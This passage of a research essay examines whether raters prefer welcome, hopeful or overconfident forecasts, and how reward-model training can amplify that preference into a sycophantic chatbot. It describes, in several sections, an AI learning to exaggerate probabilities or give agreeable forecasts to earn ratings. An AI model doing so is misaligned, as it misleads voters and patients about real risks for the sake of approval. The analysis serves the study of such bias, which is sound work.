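The bias even led people to trust false messages more than true ones, by 6 points. Many had started with a guess that was wrong in the direction their party would like. True News told them to move back toward the right answer, while Fake News told them to move further away. (The murder rate in 2016 was actually 53 per million, so a Republican who guessed 60 would have heard "greater than" only from Fake News.)

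The experiment depends on people reporting their medians honestly and carefully. If someone's first guess was hasty, and further thought would have moved it closer to their party's position, they could prefer the favorable message without any motivated reasoning. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about favorable messages, spending an average of 14.6 seconds on them and 14.8 on unfavorable ones. The results were also similar among people whose guess fell exactly halfway between their upper and lower bounds, which suggests that lopsided beliefs were not responsible.

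This is the best evidence in the debate that political wishes affect people's trust in a source, beyond the effect of their expectations. The size of the effect for forecasts is less clear. Thaler's gap of 9 points on a 100-point scale is smaller than Madson and Hillygus's gap of two to three points out of thirteen, which is about 15% to 23% of their scale. Wishes might therefore account for about half of the bias in ratings of polls, but this is little better than a guess, because the two experiments used different questions and only Thaler paid people for accurate answers. Thaler also asked about facts that were already settled, and used a news source that was always right or always wrong, which isn't much like a chatbot.

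Researchers could use the same method to study ratings of AI forecasts. They could ask a supporter of A for a median guess of A's share of the vote, say 48%, then have a chatbot predict that A will get either more or less than that. The supporter would find both predictions equally likely but would welcome only the higher one. If supporters of both candidates gave more thumbs up to predictions that favored their own side, the difference would measure the part of the agreement bonus that comes from wishes.

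### Paying people to be accurate

Some partisans may give answers they don't believe to show support for their side, which researchers call *partisan cheerleading*. For example, a Trump supporter might know that a poll is sound and still call it inaccurate. This matters when studying people's beliefs, but much less when training an AI on their ratings, because an insincere thumbs down looks the same in the data as a sincere one.

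If people are only cheerleading, paying them for accuracy should make them stop, because insincere answers cost them money. Thaler paid participants in points that raised their chance of a $10 bonus, and the bias remained. But the payments did little to discourage small exaggerations. Under the scoring rule for judging messages, someone who believed a message had a 50% chance of being true but said 60% would lose, on average, only one point out of a hundred on that question.

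Thaler also checked for cheerleading by letting half of the participants revise their original guess after seeing the message. Participants who only wanted to make a political statement could have made it with their first guess and would have had no reason to change it. They followed messages that favored their party more often than messages that didn't, which suggests that they trusted those messages more. The check isn't perfect, since someone who likes making political statements might make a second one.

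Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, tested how payments for accuracy affect actual forecasts in the week before Argentina's presidential election of October 2023. The participants, 1,162 students and alumni of a large public university, predicted the following year's inflation, unemployment and two exchange rates separately for a win by each of the three main candidates. Everyone had a chance of winning one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could earn extra chances with accurate economic forecasts, and the other half only with accurate forecasts about unrelated things, such as football results.

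Participants tended to predict better economic results under the candidate they preferred. Marino Fages measured the gap between each person's highest and lowest forecasts across the three candidates and compared the two groups.

| Forecast | Average gap without payment for accuracy | Change with payment |
|---|---|---|
| Black-market price of a dollar | 618 pesos | −170 pesos |
| Official price of a dollar | 290 pesos | −80 pesos |
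| Inflation | 57 points | −8 points |
| Unemployment | 14 points | −0.8 points |

Payment clearly reduced the gap only for the black-market exchange rate, where the gap fell by 28%. The evidence of a reduction was weaker for the official rate, and the changes for inflation and unemployment were not statistically significant.

Even the reduction for the black-market rate doesn't necessarily mean that people became less partisan. People paid for accuracy spent about half a minute longer on their answers. If they made fewer wild guesses as a result, the distance between their highest and lowest forecasts would shrink whichever candidate they preferred. A better test is the gap between the forecasts for the candidates a person liked least and most. For the black-market rate, this gap fell by 110 pesos, or 23%, from 471 pesos, although Marino Fages had not preregistered the comparison. The other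 three changes were again not statistically significant.

Payment seems to have worked mainly by making people less gloomy about the candidates they opposed, rather than less hopeful about their favorite. Most of the gap remained. Marino Fages points out that larger payments might reduce it further, but that some of it may reflect sincere disagreement about how the economy works. For example, a supporter of Javier Milei might have sincerely believed that his plan to abolish the central bank would end inflation.

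Chatbot users normally earn nothing for rating answers accurately, so they are more like the participants whose economic forecasts did not affect their chance of a prize. Developers could pay raters for accuracy, but only once the outcome is known. By then they could also score the AI's forecast directly and use the score as a training reward.

### Why the cause matters

A candidate's supporters may give a thumbs down to an accurate forecast that the candidate will probably lose, either because it disappoints them or because it surprises them. The right remedy depends on the reason.

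If surprise is the problem, raters need better information. Someone who has just seen a fair summary of the polls may no longer give A an 80% chance, and will then have less reason to distrust a source that favors B. Evidence of the source's past accuracy would help too. Suppose a good track record had raised the rater's initial confidence in the source from 50% to 95% in the election example. Hearing "B will win" would then lower that confidence only to 91%, while hearing "A will win" would raise it to 97%. The gap in confidence between the two cases would shrink from about 25 points to 6.

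Better information about the race would not be enough to remove the effect of wishes. Thaler's participants found the two messages equally likely, so neither should have surprised them more, but they still trusted the one they preferred. A source's track record might help more, because in Thaler's model wishes have less influence when there is strong evidence about the source. Developers could also look for raters who don't care who wins, but that would do little to reduce distrust caused by surprise, since those raters can still be badly wrong about the election.

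Developers also have less reason to remove the effect of expectations completely, because well-informed raters' expectations contain information about the race. Their hopes contain much less, so rating a forecast higher only because it is welcome mostly adds error to the data.

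## Ratings of good and bad news about health and personal life

Nearly everyone who asks about a patient's chances wants the patient to live. If patients and their families rate forecasts even slightly higher for being hopeful, collecting more of their ratings won't remove that bias. In an election, by contrast, supporters of rival candidates bias the ratings of a forecast in opposite directions, so some of the bias cancels out when a developer pools the ratings.

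Most of the evidence on whether people rate good news more highly than bad news comes from ratings of doctors and other people who deliver news. It shows fairly clearly that people prefer those who bring good news, but it is much less certain whether they also find good news more believable.

### Patients' ratings of hopeful doctors

In *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer* (2012), Weeks, Catalano and colleagues studied 1,193 Americans with lung or colorectal cancer that had spread before doctors diagnosed it. All had chosen chemotherapy, which can add weeks or months to their lives but can't cure the disease. Interviewers asked the patients, or people answering for those who were too ill, how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. The correct answer was "not at all likely", but about 69% of the lung cancer patients and 81%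 of the colorectal cancer patients gave another answer or said they didn't know.

The patients also reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, gave them enough information, encouraged questions and treated them with respect. The researchers combined these answers into a communication score from 0 to 100. Patients who gave their doctors higher scores were more likely to be wrong about a cure.

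| Score the patient gave | Wrong about a cure, lung cancer | Wrong about a cure, colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | 61% | 72% |
| 80–99 | 69% | 77% |
| 100 | 74% | 85% |

After adjustment for other differences between the patients, those who gave a perfect score had 1.9 times the odds of holding a mistaken belief compared with those who gave less than 80 (95% confidence interval 1.33 to 2.72).

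Weeks and colleagues took this to mean that patients think doctors communicate better when they are more optimistic about chemotherapy, and warned that honest cancer doctors might get lower ratings. They may be right, but nobody recorded what the doctors said, so the study shows only a correlation. A trusting patient might praise the doctor and expect a cure even after a frank conversation. Another might misunderstand a frank doctor and leave grateful. In a letter about the study, Weinfurt, Kim and Meropol pointed out that patients may answer such questions to express a positive attitude rather than their real estimate. Such patients might well rate their doctors generously too.

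Other research on advanced cancer is more encouraging. Patients whose doctors had discussed their prognosis had more realistic expectations of how long they would live, and their relationships with their doctors were no worse. This is also a correlation, and doctors may be more willing to be frank with patients they already get on with.

An experiment can avoid these problems by controlling what the doctor says. For *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion* (2015), Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues showed two four-minute videos to 100 patients with advanced cancer at a clinic in Houston. In each, an actor playing a doctor talked to a patient who had been through several rounds of chemotherapy and was too weak for more. One doctor said explicitly that there were no further treatments, while the other spoke vaguely of possible treatments if the patient grew stronger. Both made five empathetic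 statements and used the same body language. The actors swapped roles for half the viewers, and the researchers also randomized the order of the videos.

Of the 100 patients, 57 preferred the more optimistic doctor, 22 preferred the less optimistic one and 21 had no preference. On a compassion scale where 0 is best and 50 is worst, the more optimistic doctor had a median score of 15 and the less optimistic one 23. The message also affected ratings of trustworthiness and ability. Sixty-three patients found the more optimistic doctor trustworthy, compared with 39 for the less optimistic one, and 73 found the more optimistic doctor capable, compared with 50 for the other.

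The video study gives much better evidence that a hopeful message itself raises ratings than the survey does. It doesn't quite test forecasts, though, because neither doctor gave a probability. The optimistic doctor also gave the patient something to aim for, which viewers may have valued even if they doubted that more treatment would come. The researchers had also told viewers that the videos did not reflect the viewers' own illness, so they were judging how a doctor treated somebody else.

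The order of the videos affected the ratings about as much as the message did. Whichever doctor came second got a median compassion score of 14, compared with 23 for the first. The order was random, so it can't explain the preference for optimism, but it shows that something unrelated to a doctor's message can easily change the rating.

### Blaming the messenger

People can dislike someone for bringing bad news even when they don't doubt the news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reported eleven experiments on this. Warren (2019) describes the first in *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality*. A research assistant drew a number from a hat to decide whether a participant won an extra $2, and a colleague's only role was to read the number out. Participants who lost rated this colleague as less likeable than winners did.

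In another experiment, participants imagined hearing from a nurse whether a skin biopsy had found cancer, while a second nurse was there to schedule a follow-up appointment. Bad news made them like the first nurse less, but it didn't make them like the second nurse less. A further experiment distinguished this reaction from the dislike people feel when they hear something they disagree with.

Participants seem to have suspected the messengers of wishing them ill. Some could win 50 cents by guessing whether the next day's main headline in the *Wall Street Journal* would have an odd or even number of words. Those who guessed wrong thought the researcher who told them so had hoped they would be wrong. Stavrova's participants made a similar inference when they took a party supporter's election forecast to reflect his wishes. John and colleagues found that people disliked a messenger less when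 they knew the messenger meant well.

They also found that people disliked messengers more when the bad news was unexpected. This makes it harder to separate the effects of hopes and expectations on ratings of bad news. A patient who has felt well for months may give a grim forecast a low rating both because it is unwelcome and because it is a surprise, and the surprise may make the news feel worse.

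If people react to chatbots in the same way, a chatbot could lose a thumbs up for an accurate forecast of bad news, even if the user fully believes it. An AI trained on such ratings would learn to avoid bad news. The argument about AI training therefore does not strictly depend on its second premise, that people find agreeable forecasts more credible.

### Whether people believe good news more readily

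People don't seem to trust news more just because it is good. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (Thaler, 2022) applied the method of the fake news experiment to subjects such as infant mortality, global poverty and other people's happiness. In one question, participants guessed what percentage of children with a severe form of leukemia survive for at least five years. As in the fake news experiment, a message that the true figure was above a participant's guess should have seemed just as likely as a message that it was below, but a higher survival rate was clearly better news.

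Across 5,692 judgments by 1,521 people, participants thought good news was 0.2 percentage points less likely to be true than bad news, with a standard error of 0.7. This estimate is precise enough to make a bias toward good news of much more than 1 point unlikely. The same method did detect bias on other topics. Participants trusted news that favored their political party 5.3 points more, and news that they had done better than expected on the experiment's own questions 8.5 points more.

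An average bias of zero could result from optimists trusting good news more and pessimists trusting bad news more. Thaler tested this by comparing people whose first guesses had been too optimistic with people whose first guesses had been too pessimistic. Neither group favored good or bad news. In a separate survey, most people expected good news to make others happier, but they did not generally expect it to bias their judgment.

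The Houston patients seem to have behaved differently, since they trusted the optimistic doctor more even though the news was about someone else. But they were rating a person, while Thaler's participants were paid to judge accurately whether a statement was true. The patients also had advanced cancer, so they could easily have imagined being the patient in the video. Few of Thaler's participants probably had such a connection to childhood leukemia.

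The missing case is news about one's own future, which a worried chatbot user usually asks for. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Garrett and Sharot (2014) asked 32 people aged 18 to 33 about 80 unpleasant events, such as a burglary or a car accident. Participants estimated their own risk and the average person's, saw the actual average, and then estimated both again. They changed their estimates of their own risk more when the actual average was good news than when it was bad news. When good news was defined as an actual average lower than they had estimated, they showed a similar bias for the average person's risk, but it disappeared after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

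This fits Thaler's finding, with a bias toward good news about oneself but not about people in general. Psychologists dispute whether such experiments show a bias, because someone with no preference about the outcome could produce the same pattern. For example, a careful householder who has good reason to put their own risk of a burglary at half the average person's, and who learns that the average risk is 30%, would put their own at 15%.

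| | Average risk they had assumed | Own risk before | Own risk after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | 40% | 25.0% | 17.6% | 7.4 points down |
| Bad news | 20% | 11.1% | 17.6% | 6.5 points up |

The householder misjudged the average by 10 points and reasoned correctly in both cases, but changed their estimate more after the good news. This happens because they think their own risk is below average, as 84% of Garrett and Sharot's participants did. The difference in the example is less than a point, so it may not explain the whole effect. Garrett and Sharot adjusted for people's first estimates and the size of their errors, and the bias in estimates of personal risk remained. These adjustments help, but they don't determine how far each person should have changed their estimate. With only 32 young participants, the experiment is weak evidence about how a seriously ill person would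 respond to a prognosis.

### When the tone changes but the number doesn't

A patient may rate a prognosis highly because they found it kind or because they believed the probability. The Houston trial changed the message and kept the doctor's manner the same, while a trial in Mainz, Germany, did the reverse.

Forth, Hammerle and colleagues (2024), in *Optimistic vs Pessimistic Message Framing in Communicating Prognosis to Parents*, showed videos to 220 parents whose very premature babies had survived. In the videos, a doctor told the parents of an imaginary baby that the baby had a severe brain hemorrhage. In both versions, the baby had a 50% chance of survival and, if it survived, a 50% chance of impairment. One version gave the chances of survival and of avoiding impairment, and the other gave the risks of death and of impairment. The doctor's voice and manner also matched the wording.

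The two doctors gave numerically equivalent prognoses, but 196 parents (89%) preferred the optimistic version. Judging only by the first video they saw, parents gave the optimistic doctor 34.5 for compassion and the pessimistic one 14.9, on a scale from 5 to 50 where higher is better. They also thought the optimistic doctor was more professional and felt better informed by that doctor.

Both trials used versions of the same compassion questionnaire, so their results can be roughly compared. For the first video each person saw, changing the message in Houston shifted the average score by 6.9 points, and changing the framing in Mainz shifted it by 19.6. Tone may have more influence than content on how compassionate a doctor seems, but the viewers and illnesses were too different for the ratio to mean much. Parents whose babies had died might also have reacted differently to the optimistic doctor.

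The parents who saw the optimistic version first were more hopeful about the baby's survival, rating their optimism at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 3.6 for those who saw the pessimistic version first. Mishearing the number doesn't explain the difference, because their odds of recalling the 50% figure correctly were four times as high as the other group's, and parents who got it wrong tended to remember a lower figure. A kind delivery can thus make people more hopeful and help them remember an honest forecast, so developers would have good reason to reward it.

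*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review of 15 studies from 2023 and 2024, reports that 13 found AI answers significantly more empathetic than those of professionals. The pooled difference was equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. The studies used only text, and the raters were proxies for the patients. In one experiment covered by *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, 64 patients rated answers to real patients' questions without knowing who had written them. They gave ChatGPT an average of 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and doctors 2.70. No study seems to have asked patients to rate AI-written forecasts of their own survival, so it isn't known whether an empathetic tone would prevent low ratings when a chatbot gives bad news.

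Suppose a patient asks a chatbot how likely they are to be alive in five years, and the best estimate is 20%. A blunt answer might be, "Your chance is 20%. Most people with this condition die sooner." A kind one might be, "I'm sorry, this is hard to hear. About one in five people in your position are alive after five years, and your doctor can tell you what might affect your own chances." Both answers give the same probability, so they will get the same Brier score, 0.64 if the patient survives and 0.04 if not. A preference for the kind answer is therefore not evidence of a bias toward hopeful numbers.

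Ratings are hard to interpret when tone and number change together. Suppose a developer shows patients only a blunt answer of 20% and a kind answer of 40%, and the patients rate them 2.5 and 4.5 out of 5 on average. Two very different groups of patients could have given these ratings.

| Answer | Patients who care mostly about tone | Patients who care mostly about the number |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt, 20% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
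| Kind, 20% | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Blunt, 40% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Kind, 40% | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The developer sees only the first and last rows, which are the same for both groups. In the first group, kindness adds 1.5 points and the higher number adds 0.5. In the second, kindness adds 0.5 and the higher number adds 1.5. A chatbot could please the first group almost as well by giving its honest estimate kindly, but the second group would rate it much higher for exaggerating. If 20% is correct, saying 40% to many such patients would worsen the average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.20.

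The developer could tell the groups apart by showing patients the two missing answers and then asking what they think the chance of survival is. A patient who gives the kind 40% answer five stars but puts the chance at 20% liked the answer but didn't believe it. This question would be better than asking for separate ratings of kindness and accuracy, because tone would probably affect the accuracy rating too. The Mainz parents felt better informed by the kinder doctor.

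## What raters reward in a forecast besides agreement

A kind tone or a long explanation can raise a forecast's rating without making the forecast more accurate. A slight preference for welcome forecasts does more harm when raters can hardly tell accurate forecasts from inaccurate ones, because it could then often change which answer they choose. It will rarely do so when raters reward accuracy strongly.

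### Comparing ratings with outcomes

The best evidence on whether people can recognize a good forecast comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings from the final season with what later happened. Forecasters had explained their probabilities in writing, and the organizers showed some of these explanations as tips to forecasters on a parallel platform, who had already made their own forecasts on the same questions. These readers saw each explanation without its probability and rated its usefulness from 1 to 5, guided by a checklist of good forecasting habits such as looking for comparable past cases.

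Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 58,104 ratings of 5,190 explanations. To avoid rewarding people for picking easy questions, they compared each forecast's Brier score with that of the median of the previous eleven forecasts. The correlation between this measure of accuracy and the average rating was .07, so ratings accounted for about half a percent of the variation in accuracy.

Luck in single outcomes keeps any such correlation low, but it can't be the only reason, since an automated measure of the same explanations correlated more strongly with accuracy, at .23. The language model GPT-4o scored each explanation for sixty reasoning patterns, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias, and the researchers combined the scores using weights learned from the three earlier seasons.

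A perfect judge of the forecasts would have reached a correlation of at least .23 too. The correlation between ratings and forecast quality, leaving luck aside, could therefore be as high as .07 divided by .23, or about .30. The raters had only a limited ability to recognize a good forecast.

Raters were better at spotting bad forecasts than at ranking the rest. When Karvetski and colleagues sorted the explanations into nine equal groups by rating, forecast accuracy improved from the lowest group to the third lowest. Within the middle third and within the top third, higher ratings did not go with significantly better accuracy. A chatbot user choosing between two competent answers is probably comparing answers in this upper range, where ratings were least informative.

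### Length, facts and confidence

Ratings were much easier to predict than accuracy. The square root of an explanation's word count correlated at .62 with its average rating and at −.03 with accuracy. (Taking the square root makes twenty extra words count for more in a short explanation than in a long one.) Raters also liked explanations based on facts (.64). This was more sensible, because such explanations tended to accompany better forecasts, but raters still gave facts too much weight.

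Raters gave too little weight to overconfidence. GPT-4o checked explanations for claims that an event "will" or "will not" happen, or that the outcome was nearly certain. When the researchers considered all the patterns and length together, such claims were the strongest sign of an inaccurate forecast, yet they made almost no difference to the ratings.

The checklist may have encouraged raters to favor length, since a longer explanation can satisfy more items. But Karvetski and colleagues found a similar preference in a second dataset, where people rated how helpful explanations were and the ratings correlated at .53 with the square root of word count.

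In an earlier study of the tournament's tips, *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017) checked whether readers changed their forecasts after seeing a tip and whether the changes made the forecasts more accurate. Readers were more likely to change their forecasts after seeing highly rated tips (a correlation of .45), but those changes were no more likely to be improvements (.01).

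Highly rated tips also contained more numbers, quotations and references to news articles, while the tips that improved forecasts contained more words such as "unlikely", "though" and "whereas". Many tips had prompted only one change of forecast, so the measure of improvement is noisy. The data also overlap with Karvetski and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not independent.

### Disagreement between raters

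Raters often disagreed about the same explanation. Karvetski and colleagues looked at 850 pairs of raters who had both rated at least 100 of the same explanations. Their average Cohen's kappa was .24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to high and low ratings, pairs agreed 68.6% of the time, but kappa fell to .12 because chance alone would have produced most of that agreement.

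People don't always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons.

Disagreement among raters probably doesn't explain why the tournament ratings predicted accuracy so poorly. Each explanation had about eleven ratings on average, enough for individual quirks to largely cancel out. Two raters' scores correlated at .33, so by a standard formula, the average of eleven ratings has a reliability of about .84 out of 1. Correcting for the remaining noise would raise the correlation with accuracy only from .07 to .08. The raters as a group had fairly stable preferences, and more ratings from similar people would mostly have measured those preferences more precisely.

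### Where ratings did better

Ratings predicted a forecaster's overall accuracy better than the accuracy of a single forecast. Averaging over many questions removes much of the luck. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations, average rating correlated with accuracy at .40. The automated measure correlated at .50, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the larger tournament sample, explanation length correlated with a forecaster's accuracy at .24 but had almost no relationship with the accuracy of a single forecast. Training a chatbot usually involves comparing individual answers, however, so the weaker result for single forecasts is more relevant.

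The second dataset came from a Forecasting Research Institute experiment on teamwork, whose questions resolved in the summer of 2025. Participants predicted quantities rather than yes-or-no events, and readers rated how helpful each explanation was for updating their own forecasts. Across 42,809 explanations, ratings again correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts better than the automated measure did, though only slightly (.19 against .16). The automated measure was at a disadvantage because the researchers had trained it on the tournament and did not retrain it. Ratings were again worse at predicting which forecasters were accurate, with a correlation of .33 against the automated measure's .46.

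The two datasets differ in their questions, raters, instructions and measures of accuracy, so it is hard to say why people did better in the second. Asking what would help with a reader's own forecast may work better than asking about a checklist. Even so, a correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy.

People may also judge better when they choose between two answers, as they do for most preference data, than when they score one at a time. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked practicing lawyers to evaluate legal work in both ways, using documents that an AI had been prompted to write at three levels of quality. Direct comparisons favored the version meant to be better 67% of the time, while scores based on detailed criteria did so 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The tournament ratings might therefore understate how well people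 would choose between two forecasts, although lawyers can judge a legal memo by reading it, while the accuracy of an election forecast can't be known until the result is in.

None of these studies measures how much raters reward a forecast for agreeing with them. The tournament raters never saw the forecasters' probabilities, so they couldn't reward the ones they welcomed. Fewer than 1% of the explanations expressed a political preference, so the researchers dropped such expressions from their analysis. Some raters may have favored explanations that supported their own earlier forecasts, but the correlations can't show whether they did.

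The forecasters in both datasets were human. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) had people score the reasoning behind 170 AI forecasts to check an automated judge. On average, their scores were within half a point of the judge's on a scale with a maximum of 4. This shows that the people and the judge had similar standards, but both could still be poor guides to accuracy.

### Confident forecasts and calibrated ones

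When people do see the probabilities, they may prefer extreme ones. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two invented financial advisers who had judged how likely various stocks were to rise. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a reasonably well calibrated one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), people thought the more confident adviser had been right more often, even when this was false.

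Learning the outcome can reverse this preference for confidence. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) had 377 people guess strangers' weights from photographs with help from a fictional adviser, who was either very confident or quite unsure, and either always right or always wrong. On a credibility scale from 1 to 5, participants who never learned the true weights rated confident advisers 3.54 on average and unsure ones 3.20. Their ratings did not differ significantly between advisers who had been right and those who had been wrong.

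Other participants learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been. They rated advisers who were confident and wrong lowest, at 2.39, compared with 2.98 for those who were unsure and wrong. A third group could pay to find out, and 35% of people with a confident adviser did so at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Confidence thus made people less likely to check the adviser's accuracy, and more trusting when they couldn't check it.

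Someone who rates a forecast of next month's election is in the same position as the first group. People may become more demanding as they gain experience with a source. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports that participants who interacted repeatedly with the same advisers valued calibration over and above confidence.

People can accept probabilities in a forecast even though they mark down an adviser who sounds unsure. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) separated an adviser's confidence from the certainty of the advice in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. An adviser who began with "I am not sure" got lower ratings. But advisers who gave a baseball team a 57% chance of winning did at least as well as those who flatly predicted a win (Chicago Booth Review, *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than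 Overconfidence*, 2020). The one exception was that people disliked it when a confident adviser added "probably".

*Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice...* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), a later paper by the same researchers, tested whether people would act on uncertain advice in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. People predicted things such as football scores and then saw a prediction, usually from a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In all but one study, people tended to follow the advice more when it came with a range, though the difference was not always significant. Unlike chatbot users, participants earned money for accuracy.

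These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because Price and Stone compared moderate probabilities with extreme ones, while Gaertig and Simmons compared uncertain predictions with certain ones. Raters may like "A has a 57% chance" as much as "A will win" and still prefer 80% to 57%. If so, a chatbot would not need to feign certainty to please them, but it could get better ratings by exaggerating its probabilities.

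Raters who prefer confident forecasts can also appear to be rewarding agreement. If candidate A's supporters rate a forecast that gives A an 80% chance of winning above one that gives A 55%, they may like A's better odds or just the firmer prediction. Researchers could tell which by also showing them forecasts that give candidate B 80% and 55%. Supporters who like firm predictions would again prefer the 80% forecast, while those who like good news for A would prefer the 55% one.

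Reward models also seem to penalize hesitation. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on questions with known answers. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". This is close to the wording that Gaertig and Simmons' participants disliked, so the result may not apply to a plain percentage. An older model favored long answers, while several newer ones penalized them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias.

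Even raters who know the outcome may not want the forecast with the smallest expected error. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, reports 16 studies in which people cared more about being exactly right than about how far off they were when wrong. One example in the paper is a random number generator that produces whole numbers from 0 to 5, with an average of 3.2 and a most common result of 5. Predicting 3.2 gives the smallest average squared error but can never be exactly right, so someone with this preference would tend to choose 5. The studies used predictions of quantities, so the finding applies more to forecasts of how many seats a party will win than to forecasts of its chance of winning.

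### When a small agreement bonus is enough

How much an agreement bonus matters depends on how much raters reward accuracy. In the earlier two-by-two example, raters gave a welcome forecast an extra 0.9 points and an accurate one an extra 0.3. The table shows invented average ratings out of 5 for two groups of raters who add only 0.2 for a welcome forecast. One group still adds 0.3 for accuracy, and the other adds 0.1.

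| Forecast | Accuracy adds 0.3 | Accuracy adds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome, accurate | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Welcome, inaccurate | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Unwelcome, accurate | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Unwelcome, inaccurate | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The first group prefers an unwelcome but accurate forecast (3.8) to a welcome but inaccurate one (3.7). The second group prefers the welcome but inaccurate one (3.7 to 3.6), even though it doesn't want good news any more than the first group does.

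The real correlations give a rough idea of which group is more typical. A forecast whose accuracy was one standard deviation better had an average rating only 0.07 standard deviations higher in the tournament and 0.19 higher in the second dataset. An agreement bonus of 0.2 standard deviations would outweigh either difference. But a one-standard-deviation improvement in the tournament forecasts' underlying quality could have raised ratings by up to about 0.30, and the bonus might not outweigh that. Two answers from the same chatbot will often differ less in quality, though, and they may also be similar in length and cite the same polls, leaving the probability as the main visible difference between them.

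Being bad at judging accuracy does not by itself make raters favor forecasts of the outcomes they want. Raters who gave no extra credit for agreement would still reward length and confidence, and an AI trained on their ratings might become wordy and overconfident without favoring either candidate.

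## How a bias in ratings passes into a trained model

Even if raters only slightly prefer welcome forecasts, a chatbot trained on their ratings can end up giving such forecasts most of the time, because training can exaggerate small differences in reward. Two standard formulas show how large the exaggeration could be.

### From a slight preference to a frequent answer

The first formula turns choices into rewards. In the widely used *Bradley–Terry model*, the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, r₁ and r₂:

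P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

The gap between two forecasts' reward scores should equal the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose one over the other. Suppose raters compare two forecasts of candidate A's chances that are equal in everything else they care about, and choose the welcome one 55% of the time. The odds are 0.55 to 0.45, or 1.22 to 1, so the reward model should score the welcome forecast about 0.20 higher.

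The second formula describes what training does with that gap. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the chatbot doesn't end up writing strange text that happens to score well. A number called β sets the strength of the penalty. If training worked perfectly, the chance of each answer would be proportional to:

(its chance under the starting model) × e^(reward / β)

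With β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds of a welcome answer by e^2.0, or about 7.4. (Shapira and colleagues use the same formula but define β the other way up, so in their paper a larger β means stronger training.)

| β | Odds of a welcome answer multiplied by | Share of welcome answers, starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
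| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 93% |

When the penalty weight β is 1, a chatbot that starts out evenly split ends up with the same 55–45 split as the raters. With a weaker penalty, it becomes much more one-sided than they are. Real training only approximates this result, since reward models learn from limited data and developers stop before the chatbot reaches the optimum.

Training exaggerates a preference for accuracy in the same way. Suppose the honest forecast is the unwelcome one, and raters choose the more accurate of two equally welcome forecasts 60% of the time. Accuracy then adds 0.41 to a forecast's reward, while being welcome adds 0.20, so training with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of the honest forecast by nearly 8. If raters choose the more accurate forecast only 52% of the time, accuracy adds just 0.08, and training multiplies the odds of the welcome forecast by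 3.3. The tournament raters' weak judgment of accuracy therefore matters a good deal.

The effect also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary. Shapira and colleagues show that training hardly changes how often a model agrees with users if it almost always gave the same kind of answer before training. Suppose the probabilities a model states for A follow a bell curve around 35%, and each extra percentage point earns 0.01 more reward, so that 55% again earns 0.20 more than 35%. The average forecast then rises by 0.01 times the variance of the forecasts, divided by β. With β = 0.1 and a standard deviation of 5 points, it moves from 35% to 37.5%. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the same bias moves it four times as far, to 45%.

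The bias may pass into the model even if raters punish shameless flattery. Suppose one welcome forecast in ten is absurd, such as a 98% chance of winning for a candidate who is far behind, and raters nearly always reject it. The average reward for welcome forecasts could then fall below the average for honest ones. But training can drop the absurd forecast and still favor the other nine. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that under strong training, a few high-scoring agreeable answers can matter more than the average.

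Researchers tested whether reward differences predict which way a model will move, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made a chatbot more sycophantic, and the effect grew with the number of responses. On the remaining questions, the same procedure made it less sycophantic. This is good evidence for the prediction, though the questions had settled answers, unlike forecasts.

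### When opposing biases cancel

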